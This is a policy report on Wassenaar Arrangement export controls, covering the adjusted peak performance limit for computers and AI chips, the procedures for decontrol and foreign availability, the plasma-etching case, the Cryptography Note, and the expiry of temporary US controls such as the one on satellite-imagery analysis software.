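The first limit on adjusted peak performance (APP) was 0.75 weighted teraflops (WT). A vector computer with a peak speed of 2 teraflops had an APP of 1.8 WT and needed a licence, while a non-vector computer with the same peak speed had an APP of 0.6 WT and did not. A non-vector computer could have three times the peak speed of a vector computer before it reached the limit.

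The bureau's reasons for choosing 0.75 follow much the same logic as the floor and ceiling. American officials looked at the computers that the Defense and Energy Departments used, and at what countries such as China could already build. Chinese clusters of ordinary computers had appeared on the public list of the world's 500 fastest, so the officials accepted that they could not control that level of performance and aimed the new limit at expensive, custom-built machines.

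The negotiators also allowed for rising chip performance when they set a separate limit of 0.04 WT for the software and know-how to develop and produce computers. They based it on the chips that manufacturers expected to have in production by the end of 2007, including a planned version of the Itanium that would have had an APP of 0.0384. The limit was therefore about two years ahead of the chips on the market when Wassenaar agreed to it.

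Evans considers APP a much more modest control than CTP. CoCom and Wassenaar had meant CTP to cover every computer of military importance. With APP, Wassenaar tried only to stop the most obvious attempts to buy a supercomputer, and accepted that a patient buyer could assemble one from parts. The control can still delay such a buyer and create extra work.

Wassenaar members have since raised the APP limit several times. The Bureau of Industry and Security records an increase agreed in December 2009, and another followed in December 2015. In December 2021, the members raised the limit from 29 to 70 WT.

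The limit has grown about 93-fold in sixteen years, doubling every 29 months on average. Under CTP it had doubled every nine or ten months. A limit that doubled every two years from 2005 would have reached 192 WT by December 2021. The slower pace may mean that Wassenaar now controls a somewhat larger share of fast computers than it did at first, but it may also reflect slower growth in 64-bit performance.

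### What 64-bit arithmetic leaves out

Leaving short numbers out of the measure made sense in 2005, because weapons designers and weather forecasters needed high precision, and short-number arithmetic was mainly a feature of cheap chips for home computers. But AI models tolerate small rounding errors and chips can process short numbers much faster, so AI developers mostly use low precision, with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, and APP does not count any of this work.

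Two hypothetical chips show the effect. The first performs 60 trillion 64-bit operations a second and 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations. The second has low-precision circuits in place of most of the 64-bit ones, so it performs 5 trillion 64-bit operations a second and 4,000 trillion 8-bit operations.

| | Chip A | Chip B |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit operations per second (trillions) | 60 | 5 |
| 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | 2,000 | 4,000 |
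| APP at a weight of 0.3 (WT) | 18 | 1.5 |
| Chips needed in one computer to exceed 70 WT | 4 | 47 |

Chip B is twice as fast at low-precision AI work, but its APP is a twelfth of chip A's. Neither chip reaches the 70 WT limit on its own. Even with the vector weight of 0.9, chip A's APP would be 54 WT. A manufacturer could also improve a chip for AI and reduce its APP in the same redesign.

To cover a single chip B, Wassenaar would have to lower the limit below 1.5 WT, which would also control ordinary scientific computers that are much less useful for AI. Governments that want to restrict AI chips therefore need a different measure.

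APP also doesn't measure how quickly a computer can move data between its processors and memory, or from one processor to another, though both speeds strongly affect how well a large group of processors works together. American officials had considered including them before 2005, but they found the quantities hard to define and would have needed more confidential data from manufacturers. They instead chose a figure that exporters could calculate easily.

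## Grounds for decontrol, including foreign availability

Wassenaar members kept raising the computer limit largely because buyers could get the machines anyway. They have loosened other controls for different reasons. Raising a limit is one way to loosen a control, and the method members choose determines how much trade the change frees.

### Four ways to loosen a control

The mildest step is to move an item off the Sensitive or Very Sensitive List while keeping it on the main Dual-Use List. This ends the extra monitoring and reporting, but exporters still need a licence, so it is not decontrol in the strict sense.

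Changing a threshold frees some products from control, whoever the buyer is. In 2021, members raised the power limit for one class of lasers from 15 to 25 watts, so a 20-watt laser of that class fell below the limit. For machine tools, members would loosen a control by lowering the positioning error threshold, because a smaller error means a better machine.

An exclusion decontrols a kind of product or use without changing the threshold. Suppose members had kept the laser limit at 15 watts but exempted lasers built into surgical equipment. A 20-watt industrial laser would still need a licence, but a 100-watt surgical laser would not. An exclusion can decontrol more powerful goods than a higher threshold would, but licensing officers then have to decide which products fit the description.

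Deleting an entry loosens controls more than any other list change, but it often leaves some restrictions in place. Members also have to remove the matching software and know-how entries, another regime may still control the item, and catch-all controls still apply.

None of the regimes has a list of goods that members promise not to control. States tried this in the Declaration of London of 1909, an agreement on what navies could seize in wartime. It divided goods into absolute contraband, conditional contraband and a "free list". Evans blames its failure mainly on a rule that let each state move goods to a stricter list without other states' agreement. During the First World War, states used the rule until nearly all trade was contraband.

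### Which criterion an argument denies

A state that proposes removing an item has to show that the item fails at least one of Wassenaar's selection criteria. The usual arguments for removal closely match these criteria.

| Argument for decontrol | Criterion it denies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The item no longer matters much to armed forces | Major or key element in military capabilities | Underwater lights, removed in 2025 |
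| Buyers can get a comparable item outside the regime | Foreign availability | Chinese plasma-etching machines |
| Governments cannot stop exports of the item | Ability to control | Clusters of ordinary computers |
| No wording separates the worrying goods from the rest | Clear and objective specification | Exploits that researchers and spies both write |
| Another regime already controls the item | Other regimes | Long-range drones, though here members kept both controls |

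Foreign availability, which concerns other sellers, is easy to confuse with ability to control, which concerns a government's own exporters. A government might be able to stop its exporters from shipping a large machine that China also makes, yet be unable to stop its researchers from emailing a design that nobody else has.

Different grounds for decontrol also lead to different changes. If an item has lost all military significance, members have no reason to keep even a narrower entry. Foreign availability more naturally supports raising the control threshold, because outside suppliers often start with simpler machines while the best ones still come only from member states. If an entry's wording is unclear, members can rewrite it or add an exclusion, as they did for intrusion software.

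### The removals of December 2025

When the Wassenaar Arrangement announced the removal of certain temperature sensors and of underwater vision and light systems, the only reason it gave was that they had no military significance. Once members agreed on that, they did not need to prove that the goods were available from foreign suppliers.

The announcement gives no entry numbers or thresholds. The underwater systems probably belonged to item 8.A.2 in the marine category, which covered vision systems and lights specially designed for underwater use. The temperature sensors are harder to place, because sensors and measuring instruments appear in several categories. To check whether a particular product has been decontrolled, an exporter has to compare the new list with the old one or use the Arrangement's separate summary of changes.

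Members also did not explain what military use the lights once had, or why that use had become unimportant. The omission matters less for a deletion than for a new threshold, because nobody will have to update a deleted entry later. But it leaves other governments and companies with no precedent to cite when they argue that a similar item should be removed.

If the EU update of November 2026 included these removals, European companies needed licences for almost another year to export goods that all 42 members had agreed were harmless. They could also have missed the change. AEB lists the update's new controls in some detail and warns companies that some goods may have left the list, but it doesn't name any.

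### The American procedure for foreign availability

Wassenaar's criteria leave open how much foreign supply is enough, but the United States has a formal test. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the procedure, and BIS's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, part 768 of the American export regulations, sets out the steps:

1. A company, trade association or other party submits a claim with evidence. One of the department's technical advisory committees can also start the process, and so can the Secretary of Commerce.
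2. BIS decides whether the evidence suggests that foreign availability may exist. If it does, BIS opens an assessment and announces it in the *Federal Register*.
3. BIS gathers more evidence from industry, foreign governments, the Defense and State Departments and the intelligence agencies.
4. BIS judges the evidence by four criteria and recommends a finding to the Secretary.
5. The Secretary decides within four months of the start of the assessment and sends the result for publication within five.
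6. If the finding is positive, the Secretary lifts the national-security control, unless the President overrides the finding. For an item available to a "controlled country", such as China, the State Department first takes a proposal to the other members of the regime.

The Secretary has a shorter deadline of 90 days when an advisory committee makes the claim, and no deadline for assessments that the department starts itself.

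A company that has just been denied a licence can use a narrower version of the procedure, with 90 days to argue that the customer could buy a comparable item elsewhere. If it succeeds, the Secretary approves only the items, quantities and countries in that application. The regulation also requires the Secretary to refuse if the sale would by itself defeat the purpose of the control, so that exporters can't use individual licences to undo the control.

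Parts of the regulation are outdated. It is based on the Export Administration Act of 1979, most of which Congress repealed in 2018, and the version in force in June 2026 still provided for consultations with "the former COCOM regime". Its list of 25 controlled countries includes Estonia, Romania and Ukraine, and seven of the 25 are now Wassenaar members. The regulation applies only to national-security controls. If the government also controls an item for foreign-policy reasons, a finding of foreign availability does not oblige it to lift the foreign-policy control.

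### What officials have to find

All four criteria must be met, and each has a definition that affects the result.

An item is "available in fact" to a country that makes it or can get it from a third country. For destinations other than the controlled countries, a foreign item ordinarily does not count as available if buyers can get it only under a security licence from a government that cooperates with the United States. For example, a machine that South Korea can buy from Japan only with such a Japanese licence ordinarily does not count as available to South Korea.

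The item must also come from a "non-U.S. source", meaning a supplier outside American jurisdiction. This is broader than Wassenaar's criterion, which counts only supply from outside the Arrangement. A company in another Wassenaar country could satisfy the American definition, but the other members would answer that they already control that company's exports. The United States could therefore find foreign availability under its own rules and still have a weak case for decontrol at Wassenaar.

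For a controlled country, "sufficient quantity" means enough to meet its military needs, so that American exports would not add significantly to its military potential. Suppose its weapons programmes need 50 machines, a local company can build 60, and civilian factories want 2,000. The supply is sufficient, even though most civilian buyers would have to buy abroad. An American manufacturer could win a large market after decontrol, which explains why a company would petition to sell a product that already counts as available in the country.

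"Comparable quality" means that the foreign item has the characteristics listed in the control entry and is similar in other important respects. BIS compares function, technical approach, performance, ease of maintenance and service life. A foreign machine that matches the American one's specifications but breaks down often should therefore not qualify as comparable.

The evidence suggested in the regulation includes catalogues, advertisements, sales receipts, photographs and eyewitness reports of a machine in use, all of which a petitioner could collect without secret information. When assessing quantity, officials may also consider evidence that a country is not trying to buy the item in the West, presumably because it already has enough. One kind of evidence is usually not enough to meet a criterion.

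Petitioners may also estimate the economic effect of the control, although Wassenaar's proposal form has no place for such an estimate. But economic harm is not one of the four criteria, so it cannot make up for weak evidence of supply.

After a positive finding, the Secretary must also decontrol similar items that perform no better than the decontrolled one. Otherwise an exporter could ship the better item without a licence but still need one for the worse item.

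### The President's override

The President can keep a control despite a finding of foreign availability by deciding that the control's absence would harm national security. This National Security Override lasts six months, during which the United States must negotiate with the supplying countries' governments to end the availability. The President can extend it by up to twelve months after certifying to Congress that the talks are making progress.

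The override can delay decontrol by at most 18 months. If the talks with supplier countries fail, BIS must lift the licence requirement for the destinations covered by the assessment. If they succeed, BIS keeps the control but lifts the requirement for countries that agreed to stop supplying the item. A petitioner can appeal against a negative finding but not against an override.

This arrangement made sense when the rival supplier was likely to be in a friendly country that the United States could persuade to adopt the control. It works badly when the buyer's own industry makes the item, because the regulation would require the President to ask the target government to stop its companies from supplying domestic factories.

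### How often petitions succeed

The public record is too limited to calculate a success rate for foreign availability assessments. BIS's *Office of Technology Evaluation* page describes the programme as a way to reduce licensing burdens where foreign supply has made controls ineffective. It lists notices from only one assessment, on plasma-etching equipment, which ended in a positive finding.

BIS must announce every assessment it opens in response to a petition, and it must publish negative findings too, so there should be notices for any other recent cases. But it can reject a petition for lack of evidence without announcing it, and the page may not include older assessments from the CoCom years. The one listed case succeeded, but a single case is weak evidence of a company's chances.

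The procedure seems to be rarely used. Part 768 also provides for faster licensing of exports to friendly countries where a foreign product of similar quality is available, but in June 2026 the supplement meant to list the eligible items was empty.

### The plasma-etching case

Chipmakers use etching to cut patterns into a silicon wafer. In plasma dry etching, an electrically charged gas removes the material. "Anisotropic" machines cut downwards much faster than sideways, which leaves the straight walls that small circuits need. Chips made this way go into mobile phones as well as radars and satellites.

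Wassenaar controlled these machines under item 3.B.1.c, and the United States controlled them under 3B001.c. On 16 July 2014 the trade association Semiconductor Equipment and Materials International (SEMI) petitioned BIS to recognise that Chinese companies already made comparable machines. BIS opened an assessment on 8 September and asked the public for comments.

Besides using documents, BIS visited a company in China that made machines meeting the entry's parameters and a chip factory there that used a Chinese machine, according to the notice in the Federal Register (2015). The visits were good evidence that the equipment existed and that at least one customer found it usable. The notice also states that China had enough machines of comparable quality, but it gives no production figures or test results, so outsiders could not check the two criteria that were hardest to meet.

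BIS published the positive finding on 9 February 2015, almost exactly at the five-month deadline. By then it had sent the State Department a proposal to remove the Wassenaar entry.

The United States eased its own controls on the machines before Wassenaar acted. In a 2015 rule, BIS made the machines eligible for License Exception CIV, which allowed shipments to civilian buyers without an individual licence. The rule also covered the software and know-how for developing and producing them. It changed three entries on the US control list but did not change the Wassenaar list.

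Wassenaar members appear to have accepted the proposal at their December 2015 Plenary and deleted item 3.B.1.c. If the deletion was among the changes that became American law in September 2016, removing the entry took 26 months from SEMI's petition, even though BIS met its deadline and the members agreed in the first year.

American controls on etching equipment returned in October 2023. BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) built on rules introduced the previous October to restrict China's military modernisation and its ability to violate human rights. The new entry reused the number 3B001.c but covered equipment that was more specialised, for advanced chips, than the old entry had.

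The EU followed two years later. The University of Liège and ChemRadar, a trade site, both list etching equipment among the items added to the EU's control list in November 2025. The regimes had not agreed on some of these additions.

The 2015 finding may still have been correct even though controls later returned. BIS had found that China could make machines that met the old parameters, but China could still have depended on imports for more advanced ones. The American government's concern had also changed. Under part 768, officials considered whether China's military already had enough machines. By 2022 the government wanted to slow the development of advanced chips more broadly, so better machines in a civilian factory could matter too.

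### How much availability should count

The case for decontrol is that when a buyer can quickly get a comparable machine from another supplier, refusing a licence loses the exporter a sale but barely affects the buyer. The other supplier gains the revenue and the experience. A control that lasts long enough can even help create a competitor, as happened with India's supercomputer.

Critics can accept this reasoning and still dispute that the foreign item is comparable, because comparability depends heavily on how the entry defines the item. Suppose an entry covers every machine that can cut features of 180 nanometres or less. It covers both a Chinese machine that can cut 150-nanometre features and an American one that can cut 20-nanometre features. If officials compare the Chinese machine only with the entry's threshold, they will find that the item is available abroad and decontrol both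 machines, but if they compare it with the American machine, they will find no foreign equivalent.

Members could solve the problem in this example by raising the threshold, decontrolling machines down to 150 nanometres and keeping the control on those that do better. In the etching case, a new threshold might have left Wassenaar with an entry that members could adjust as the technology changed. But American companies probably earned most from their newest machines, so this compromise would have given them less of what they wanted.

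Rival products can also be unreliable or scarce. The American criteria, as written, address both problems by requiring officials to consider service life and maintenance as well as quantity. Wassenaar's criterion refers only to "comparable" items, so each delegation applies its own standard. A delegation that wants to keep a control can therefore cite any respect in which the foreign product is worse.

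Another objection is that licensing has purposes besides denying goods to buyers. Evans lists several, including delaying illegitimate programmes, raising their costs and making trade in sensitive goods easier to track. A control can serve some of these purposes even when another supplier exists. The Australia Group's listing of the tetanus bacterium rests on a similar argument. The American test excludes this benefit because it defines a control as ineffective if it cannot restrict a country's access to militarily important goods.

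The objection is strongest where few people buy the item and an order is therefore informative. It is weak for equipment used in thousands of ordinary factories, because nearly all the applications will be innocent and a suspicious buyer can go to a supplier that does not require a licence. Evidence of foreign supply seems a good reason to decontrol products of the same standard, but a much poorer reason to delete an entry that also covers products far more advanced than anything outside suppliers sell.

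### Why lifted controls are hard to restore

To put an item back on the list, a state has to show that the item meets every criterion, including the one on foreign availability. The removal may have made this harder, because companies in member states have shipped the item freely, buyers may have resold or copied it, and suppliers outside the regime have had more time to improve their own versions.

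Decontrol also changes companies' political position. Companies that once had to persuade their governments to end a restriction now have customers and factories that depend on free trade, and they can tell their governments which contracts they would lose under a new control.

Under American law, the United States can restore a national control fairly easily. If BIS learns that foreign availability has ended, it can recommend a new finding, and the Secretary can restore the control after publishing a notice. The restored control does not bind suppliers elsewhere, so the United States needs other producing countries to agree if it wants the control to work. For machines already delivered, it can at most restrict spare parts and servicing.

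The United States took almost eight years from the December 2015 Plenary to reintroduce the etching controls, and the EU took almost ten, partly because governments did not at first want them back. When they did, they acted outside the consensus process that had removed the earlier entry.

These difficulties justify caution, but officials could use the same argument to keep any entry on the list forever. The argument is stronger when a new use or a better version of the item is likely. Chipmaking equipment improves constantly, so a government could foresee that it might want to control it again. Anyone who wanted to keep underwater lights on the list would have to explain what new military use might make removing them a mistake.

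### How consensus protects old entries

Removing an item from the list requires consensus, just as adding one does, so a single member can block either. If one member wants to control a sensor and the other 41 think the control is pointless, that member cannot get the sensor listed, but the 41 cannot remove it if it is already there. The sensor's status therefore depends on what members decided years earlier, possibly when the technology and the membership were different.

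Because deletions require unanimity, a proposal that almost every member supports can still fail. If each of the 42 members were 98 per cent likely to accept a deletion and decided independently, all of them would accept it only 43 per cent of the time. Real members influence one another and trade concessions, so this is not an estimate of how often deletions pass.

A member may hold out because it sees a military use that others have missed. It may also have commercial reasons. A country that does not make the sensor loses no exports by keeping it under control, and a country whose companies sell a competing product may gain from a rule that slows their rivals. A member may also hold out to get something in return for its agreement.

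Unrelated political disputes can also delay uncontroversial deletions, along with new controls. In an explanatory memorandum for the 2025 EU list, the European Commission wrote that the regimes had adopted few changes in 2024 because Russia's behaviour made agreement difficult. Wassenaar members, including Russia, still agreed on the removals of December 2025. Russia presumably has more reason to resist new controls, which other members could apply to Russian buyers, than to oppose removing old ones on temperature sensors and underwater lights.

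National practice worsens the imbalance, because a state may add entries to the common list in its own controls but may not remove them. A government that considers an entry obsolete can therefore only make licences easier to get, through exceptions or a more lenient review policy, while it tries to persuade every other member to delete the entry.

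## Exemptions and expiry dates that take effect without a new vote

Old entries are hard to remove because changing the text of a control list requires consensus. But members can agree in advance that a control will stop applying on a set date or after a certain event, such as the publication of a design. They need consensus to adopt that rule, but not another vote when it takes effect. The United States uses a similar method for new controls, putting items on a temporary national list that they drop off unless officials act.

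### Published information and basic research

Wassenaar's controls on software and technology do not cover anything "in the public domain", which the list defines as available without restrictions on further dissemination. Copyright doesn't count as a restriction, so a published textbook is exempt, but a manual given only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement isn't.

Information becomes exempt when it is published, and exporters decide for themselves whether it counts as public. A licensing officer usually considers the question only if someone asks or an investigation begins. As engineers publish more about an older technology, the controls on know-how cover less of it, even if the wording of the list entry never changes.

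The exemption's weakness is that one person can release a dangerous design from control for everyone by publishing it, and no government can reverse this. Companies seldom want to publish valuable know-how, because their competitors would get it too. Researchers have more reason to publish. Governments can limit the exemption by treating first publication as an export, because the exemption covers only information that is already public. An author who sends a controlled method to a foreign journal may then need a licence.

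The exemption for basic scientific research is harder to apply because it depends on purpose. It covers work done principally to learn about fundamental principles and not primarily aimed at a practical goal. In 2012 the Dutch government made the virologist Ron Fouchier apply for an export licence before sending an American journal a paper on how H5N1 bird flu could spread between ferrets. Fouchier's side argued that the work was basic research. A Dutch court sided with the government in 2013, but an appeal court set the ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, so the case did not establish where basic research ends.

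Under Bureau of Industry and Security guidance, American controls do not cover a compiled encryption program if its source code is also public and the publisher has given any required notice. Companies often build open-source code into closed products, but this does not make those products public. For example, a company that builds a free encryption library into a closed video-conferencing program has made a new item and has to assess the whole program. A short-lived American rule of January 2025 also exempted published AI model weights.

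### Software on general sale

The General Software Note exempts software in the public domain and programs that the public can buy from stock at retail and install without substantial help from the supplier. It also exempts the minimum compiled code needed to install, run, maintain or repair equipment whose export a government has already authorised. A factory that has imported a licensed machine tool can therefore receive a repair patch for it without a second licence, but probably not an upgrade that makes the machine more precise.

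The United Arab Emirates belongs to none of the regimes, but its *Cabinet Resolution of 2025 Regarding the Schedule of Goods Subject to Control* (2025) reprints the note and states that the note "overrides any control" in the software sections of Categories 1 to 9. A new software entry therefore does not cover programs already on general sale unless drafters also change the note.

The retail exemption in the General Software Note no longer applies to information-security software, including encryption, which has a stricter exemption of its own.

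### The conditions of the Cryptography Note

The main encryption entry, 5.A.2, covers products that keep data confidential with a symmetric key longer than 56 bits. A symmetric key is a secret number used to both encrypt and decrypt a message. Ordinary products now use 128- or 256-bit keys, so without exemptions the entry would cover most phones, laptops and web browsers.

The Cryptography Note removes most such products. As printed in the UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025), the note exempts a finished product that meets four conditions:

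1. The public can buy it without restriction, from stock, at retail. The sale can take place over the counter, by post, online or by telephone.
2. The user cannot easily change how the encryption works.
3. The user can install it without further substantial support from the supplier.
4. The supplier will give the authorities details on request, so that they can check the other conditions.

An explanatory note also requires that the product be of potential interest to a wide range of individuals and businesses, and that buyers be able to learn its price and main functions without consulting the seller. A simple price enquiry does not count as a consultation.

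The table applies these tests to two hypothetical products. One is a £3 messaging app sold in an app store. The other is a £40,000 device that encrypts traffic between data centres and is built to order for banks and defence ministries.

| Condition | Messaging app | Specialised encryption device |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted retail sale | Yes, anyone can download it | No, the maker negotiates each contract |
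| Encryption the user cannot easily change | Yes | No, customers can load their own algorithms |
| Installation without substantial support | Yes | No, the maker's engineers install it |
| Details available to the authorities | Yes | Yes |
| Wide potential interest | Yes | No |
| Price and functions known before purchase | Yes | No, buyers have to ask for a quotation |
| **Result** | **Exempt** | **Still controlled** |

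A product must meet every condition to qualify for the exemption. If the maker of an exempt app also produced a version that let a foreign ministry install its own algorithm, that version would not qualify, but the app store version would remain exempt.

The note also covers components and compiled software designed for an existing exempt product. A company can export a replacement part for a mass-market phone even if no shop sells it separately. Security must not be the part's main function, and the part must not change or add to the phone's encryption. Its features must be fixed rather than made to a customer's specification, and the authorities must be able to get details about it.

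The note does not cover tools for breaking encryption or getting past a phone's lock, which fall under a separate entry, 5.A.4. A company that sold a phone-cracking kit online at a published price would still need a licence to export it. Unpublished know-how for developing encryption products also remains controlled.

Because the note has no technical threshold, advances in encryption don't make it outdated. The list now names several kinds of algorithm designed to withstand attack by quantum computers. A messaging app that adopts one of them stays exempt as long as its maker keeps selling it in the same way. The 56-bit limit in the entry is badly out of date, but that matters little for consumer products while the note applies.

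### Freeing a product by selling it widely

Exporters usually apply these tests themselves, and a company can bring a product within the note by changing how it sells it. Suppose a firm sells a file-encryption program only to governments, for £5,000 a copy. It then locks the choice of algorithms, cuts the price to £50 and offers the program to everyone online. The program may be as secure as before, but it no longer needs a licence. The firm does not have to prove foreign availability or persuade any government that the program has lost its military value.

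To help guard against sham retail sales, the note lets officials consider the quantity sold, the price, the skill a user needs, the usual customers and sales channels, and whether the supplier turns some buyers away. If the maker of the £40,000 device put it in a web shop, officials could still find that it interests only a few specialised customers. They have much less reason to object to the £50 program, because thousands of ordinary businesses might want it.

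An exporter can therefore help bring about its own exemption by selling a product widely. Governments accept the exemption because they cannot realistically keep a product that is on sale everywhere from a particular buyer. If the firm later withdraws the program from general sale, new exports will need a licence again, but copies already sold will stay in circulation.

### The 64-bit limit and its removal

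Until 1998, the General Software Note exempted mass-market encryption software along with other retail software. That December, the Arrangement's 33 members removed encryption software from that note and wrote the first version of the Cryptography Note, which exempted retail products only if their symmetric keys were no longer than 64 bits. The change loosened controls on encryption hardware, which the General Software Note had never exempted, but imposed controls on retail software with longer keys.

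Privacy groups objected at once. Electronic Frontiers Australia, a civil-liberties group, warned of "the threat of global surveillance", according to IT World Canada's *Groups condemn Wassenaar crypto pact*. The Internet Architecture Board and the Internet Engineering Steering Group, which oversee internet standards, argued in *Harmful changes to Wassenaar Arrangement* (1998) that the restriction would leave the internet vulnerable and slow electronic commerce. They expected smaller countries to suffer most, because those countries might lack the market or expertise to make their own encryption products.

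A fixed key length also becomes less secure as computers improve. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so an attacker who tries every key has 256 times as much work with 64 bits as with 56. But if computers double in speed every 18 months, they become 256 times as fast in 12 years. A company that lengthened its keys to keep customers safe would have lost the exemption.

In December 2000 the members removed the key-length limit from the note. The United States adopted the change in a rule of 6 June 2002 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2002). Sellers of mass-market products had to wait those 18 months because an exemption, like any other change to the list, must first be written into national law. After that, it covers new products without further action.

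Members later widened the exemptions. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Dual-Use List* (1999) applied the same conditions to every item, so a component had to be on retail sale itself to be exempt; separate rules for components came later. In December 2009 members added another note, exempting products whose encryption only supports another purpose, such as a washing machine that encrypts its maintenance data. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Identifying Encryption Items* explains that this focused the controls on computing, communications, networking and information security. The later UK text no longer has a separate note of this kind, but names the main types of product it controls and excludes many connected consumer devices.

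### How much licensing work the exemption saved

No government seems to have published how many licences or reviews the Cryptography Note made unnecessary, but the American rules show which steps officials dropped for a typical mass-market product with a key longer than 64 bits.

| Period | American treatment |
|---|---|
| Before June 2002 | Not eligible for mass-market treatment |
| From June 2002 | No licence for most destinations after a 30-day government review |
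| Later, until 2021 | Most makers classified their own products but reported them every year |
| Since March 2021 | Most makers classify their own products and send no annual report |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's summary of the 2002 rule describes the 30-day review. The law firm Wiley describes the end of annual reporting in *Commerce Eases Encryption Export Controls Reporting Requirements*. According to the bureau, the American rule that carried out the 2009 changes also ended the requirement that exporters send separate classification requests to the bureau and to an encryption office at Fort Meade, where the National Security Agency has its headquarters.

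Depending on the product, Bureau of Industry and Security guidance still requires some exporters to request an official classification or report their sales twice a year. The exemption has moved much of the checking from officials to companies, which saves time but makes a company's mistake less likely to be found before the product leaves the country.

### Validity notes

An expiry date ends a control without anyone having to show that the product has become common. The 64-bit limit seems to have had one. According to an account that circulated soon after the 1998 agreement, the limit would expire after two years unless members unanimously agreed to renew it. Members removed the limit in December 2000, but if that account is right, any one of them could have ended it by blocking its renewal.

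Wassenaar calls such a date a validity note. As Evans explains, it is a sunset clause for a single entry, which members use when the text has to change immediately but they have not had time to consider all the effects of the new wording. Three were active in 2012:

- Mobile communications interception equipment, item 5.A.1.i
- Information security that does not use cryptography, item 5.A.2.a.7
- A particular type of semiconductor laser, item 6.A.5.d.1.d.1.d

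Controls on mobile interception equipment remain on the list under a different number, so members evidently decided to keep that control in some form.

Under the consensus rule, one member cannot delete a permanent entry that the other 41 want to keep. If the entry has a validity note, however, that member can make the control lapse by refusing to renew it.

An expiry date can make a new control easier to adopt. A government that doubts the case for the control can accept a two-year trial, knowing it can veto renewal. The government that proposed the control then has to show that it works, whereas the doubters would have to show that it doesn't in order to remove a permanent entry.

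An expiry date takes effect without any test of the technology, so an entry can lapse because a member refuses renewal for unrelated reasons, such as a dispute over sanctions. Members may also renew an entry every time out of habit, so that the expiry date adds meetings but no scrutiny. If a country copied the entry into its own law without the date, its exporters must wait for their government to remove it, even after it lapses from the list agreed in Vienna.

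### Why the regimes have no general expiry rule

None of the four regimes has a general sunset clause requiring members to remove or reassess every entry after a set period. The main reason is probably the consensus rule. Under such a clause, any single member could end a control by waiting for its expiry date and refusing to renew it. A state under sanctions could dismantle the common list over a few years, or demand concessions for each renewal. That risk is greater for lists on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, where members consider wrongly removing a control worse than keeping an unnecessary one.

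The workload would also be heavy. The American list had about 500 entries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (2012), though many did not come from Wassenaar. If 300 Wassenaar entries each expired after five years, members would have to consider 60 renewals a year, as many as all the proposals the Experts Group handled when Evans described it. Most would need no change, and reviewing them would leave delegates less time for the ones that did.

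A compulsory review date would be safer because it would put an old entry on the agenda but leave the control in force unless every member agreed to lift it. The review could show that an entry was obsolete, but a single member could still block its removal. Wassenaar's proposal form already has a space for a review date, although the state that proposed the fibre-laser control left it blank.

### The American temporary list

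The United States uses controls with expiry dates to cover new technology while it waits for a regime to decide. A 2012 rule created the 0Y521 series of temporary entries, in which Y stands for a letter from A to E that shows whether the item is equipment, material, software or technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes the series as a holding place for items that existing entries do not cover.

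The Commerce Department can add an item if the Defense and State Departments agree. They must find that the item gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy justifies controlling it. The control takes effect when the final rule appears in the *Federal Register*. Exporters then need a licence for every country except Canada, with few exceptions, and officials decide applications case by case.

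The entry lasts a year. The bureau can extend it twice, for a year each time, but only if the government has proposed a matching control to the relevant regime. If nobody extends the entry or moves the item to a permanent one, the item becomes "EAR99", the American term for goods that fall under the export regulations but have no entry of their own. Most exports of EAR99 goods need no licence.

Of the 43 public comments on the wider proposal, 19 concerned this series. Most of these commenters welcomed the idea, but some thought three years was too long. The bureau answered that a shorter period would not give the regimes time to consider an item. It then allowed the Under Secretary for Industry and Security to extend an entry beyond three years on national-security or foreign-policy grounds. The final rule therefore has no absolute time limit, although each extension needs a published decision.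 Companies cannot use the normal appeals process to challenge a listing.

Four cases show how differently a temporary listing can end.

| Item | Decision by a regime | End of the temporary listing |
|---|---|---|
| Biosensor systems | The Australia Group declined to control them | Lapsed in March 2014, after one year |
| Targets for producing tritium | The Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed in June 2017 to control them | Moved to a permanent entry |
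| An epoxy that hides components from X-ray imaging | None reported | Due to lapse in November 2016 |
| Software for analysing satellite imagery | No Wassenaar agreement reported | Due to lapse in January 2023 |

The biosensor case followed the rule's intended course. The United States listed the systems in March 2013 and submitted a proposal to the Australia Group. The group rejected it, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Technical Amendments to the Export Administration Regulations* (2014) records that the government neither sought further talks nor extended its own control. The control lapsed, which made moot one commenter's warning of "chilling effects toward academic research". In the tritium case, by contrast, the Bureau created permanent entry 1A231 after the nuclear group agreed.

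### Software that analyses satellite imagery

The longest test of the series began on 6 January 2020, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) listed software for training a neural network (a program that learns patterns from examples) to find objects in satellite and aerial images. The user marks examples of an object, such as a vehicle, and examples of other things. The software evens out differences in scale, colour and rotation among the examples of the object, trains the network on both sets, and then searches new images for matches.

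The entry covered only software with all of these features, including a graphical interface for marking the objects, so it would not have covered a program that trained a similar network through typed commands. This narrow scope excluded most image-recognition software, but it also made it easy for developers to design software that avoided the control.

The United States submitted a proposal to Wassenaar within the first year. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) explains that the Arrangement did not formally convene in 2020 because of the pandemic, and that its limited meetings in 2021 left too little time to discuss the proposal. The bureau extended the control in January 2021 and January 2022 so that American delegates could try again. If every Wassenaar entry had needed renewal, the cancelled meetings of 2020 could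 have ended controls without any decision to lift them.

No Wassenaar control seems to have followed. The table of temporary entries in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* gives 6 January 2023 as the date the satellite software would become EAR99, and records no later extension. When the nuclear group accepted the tritium proposal, the bureau moved those items from the table to a permanent entry. The satellite software is still in the table with its 2023 date, so the control almost certainly lapsed after three years.

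Even if Wassenaar had agreed to the control at its December 2022 Plenary, the bureau would have had only about a month to act before the temporary control ended. The main American rule for that year's changes did not appear until October 2023, so the bureau would have needed a separate rule, or an extension by the Under Secretary, to avoid a nine-month gap.

The government apparently did not use the Under Secretary's power to keep the control. It may have concluded that the control did little good while foreign companies could sell similar software without an American licence, but it published no assessment, and because the control expired automatically, it did not have to make one. Automatic expiry is useful when a control has plainly failed to win support, but it leaves other governments without an explanation of whether the control ended because the danger had passed or because the time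 for negotiation had run out.

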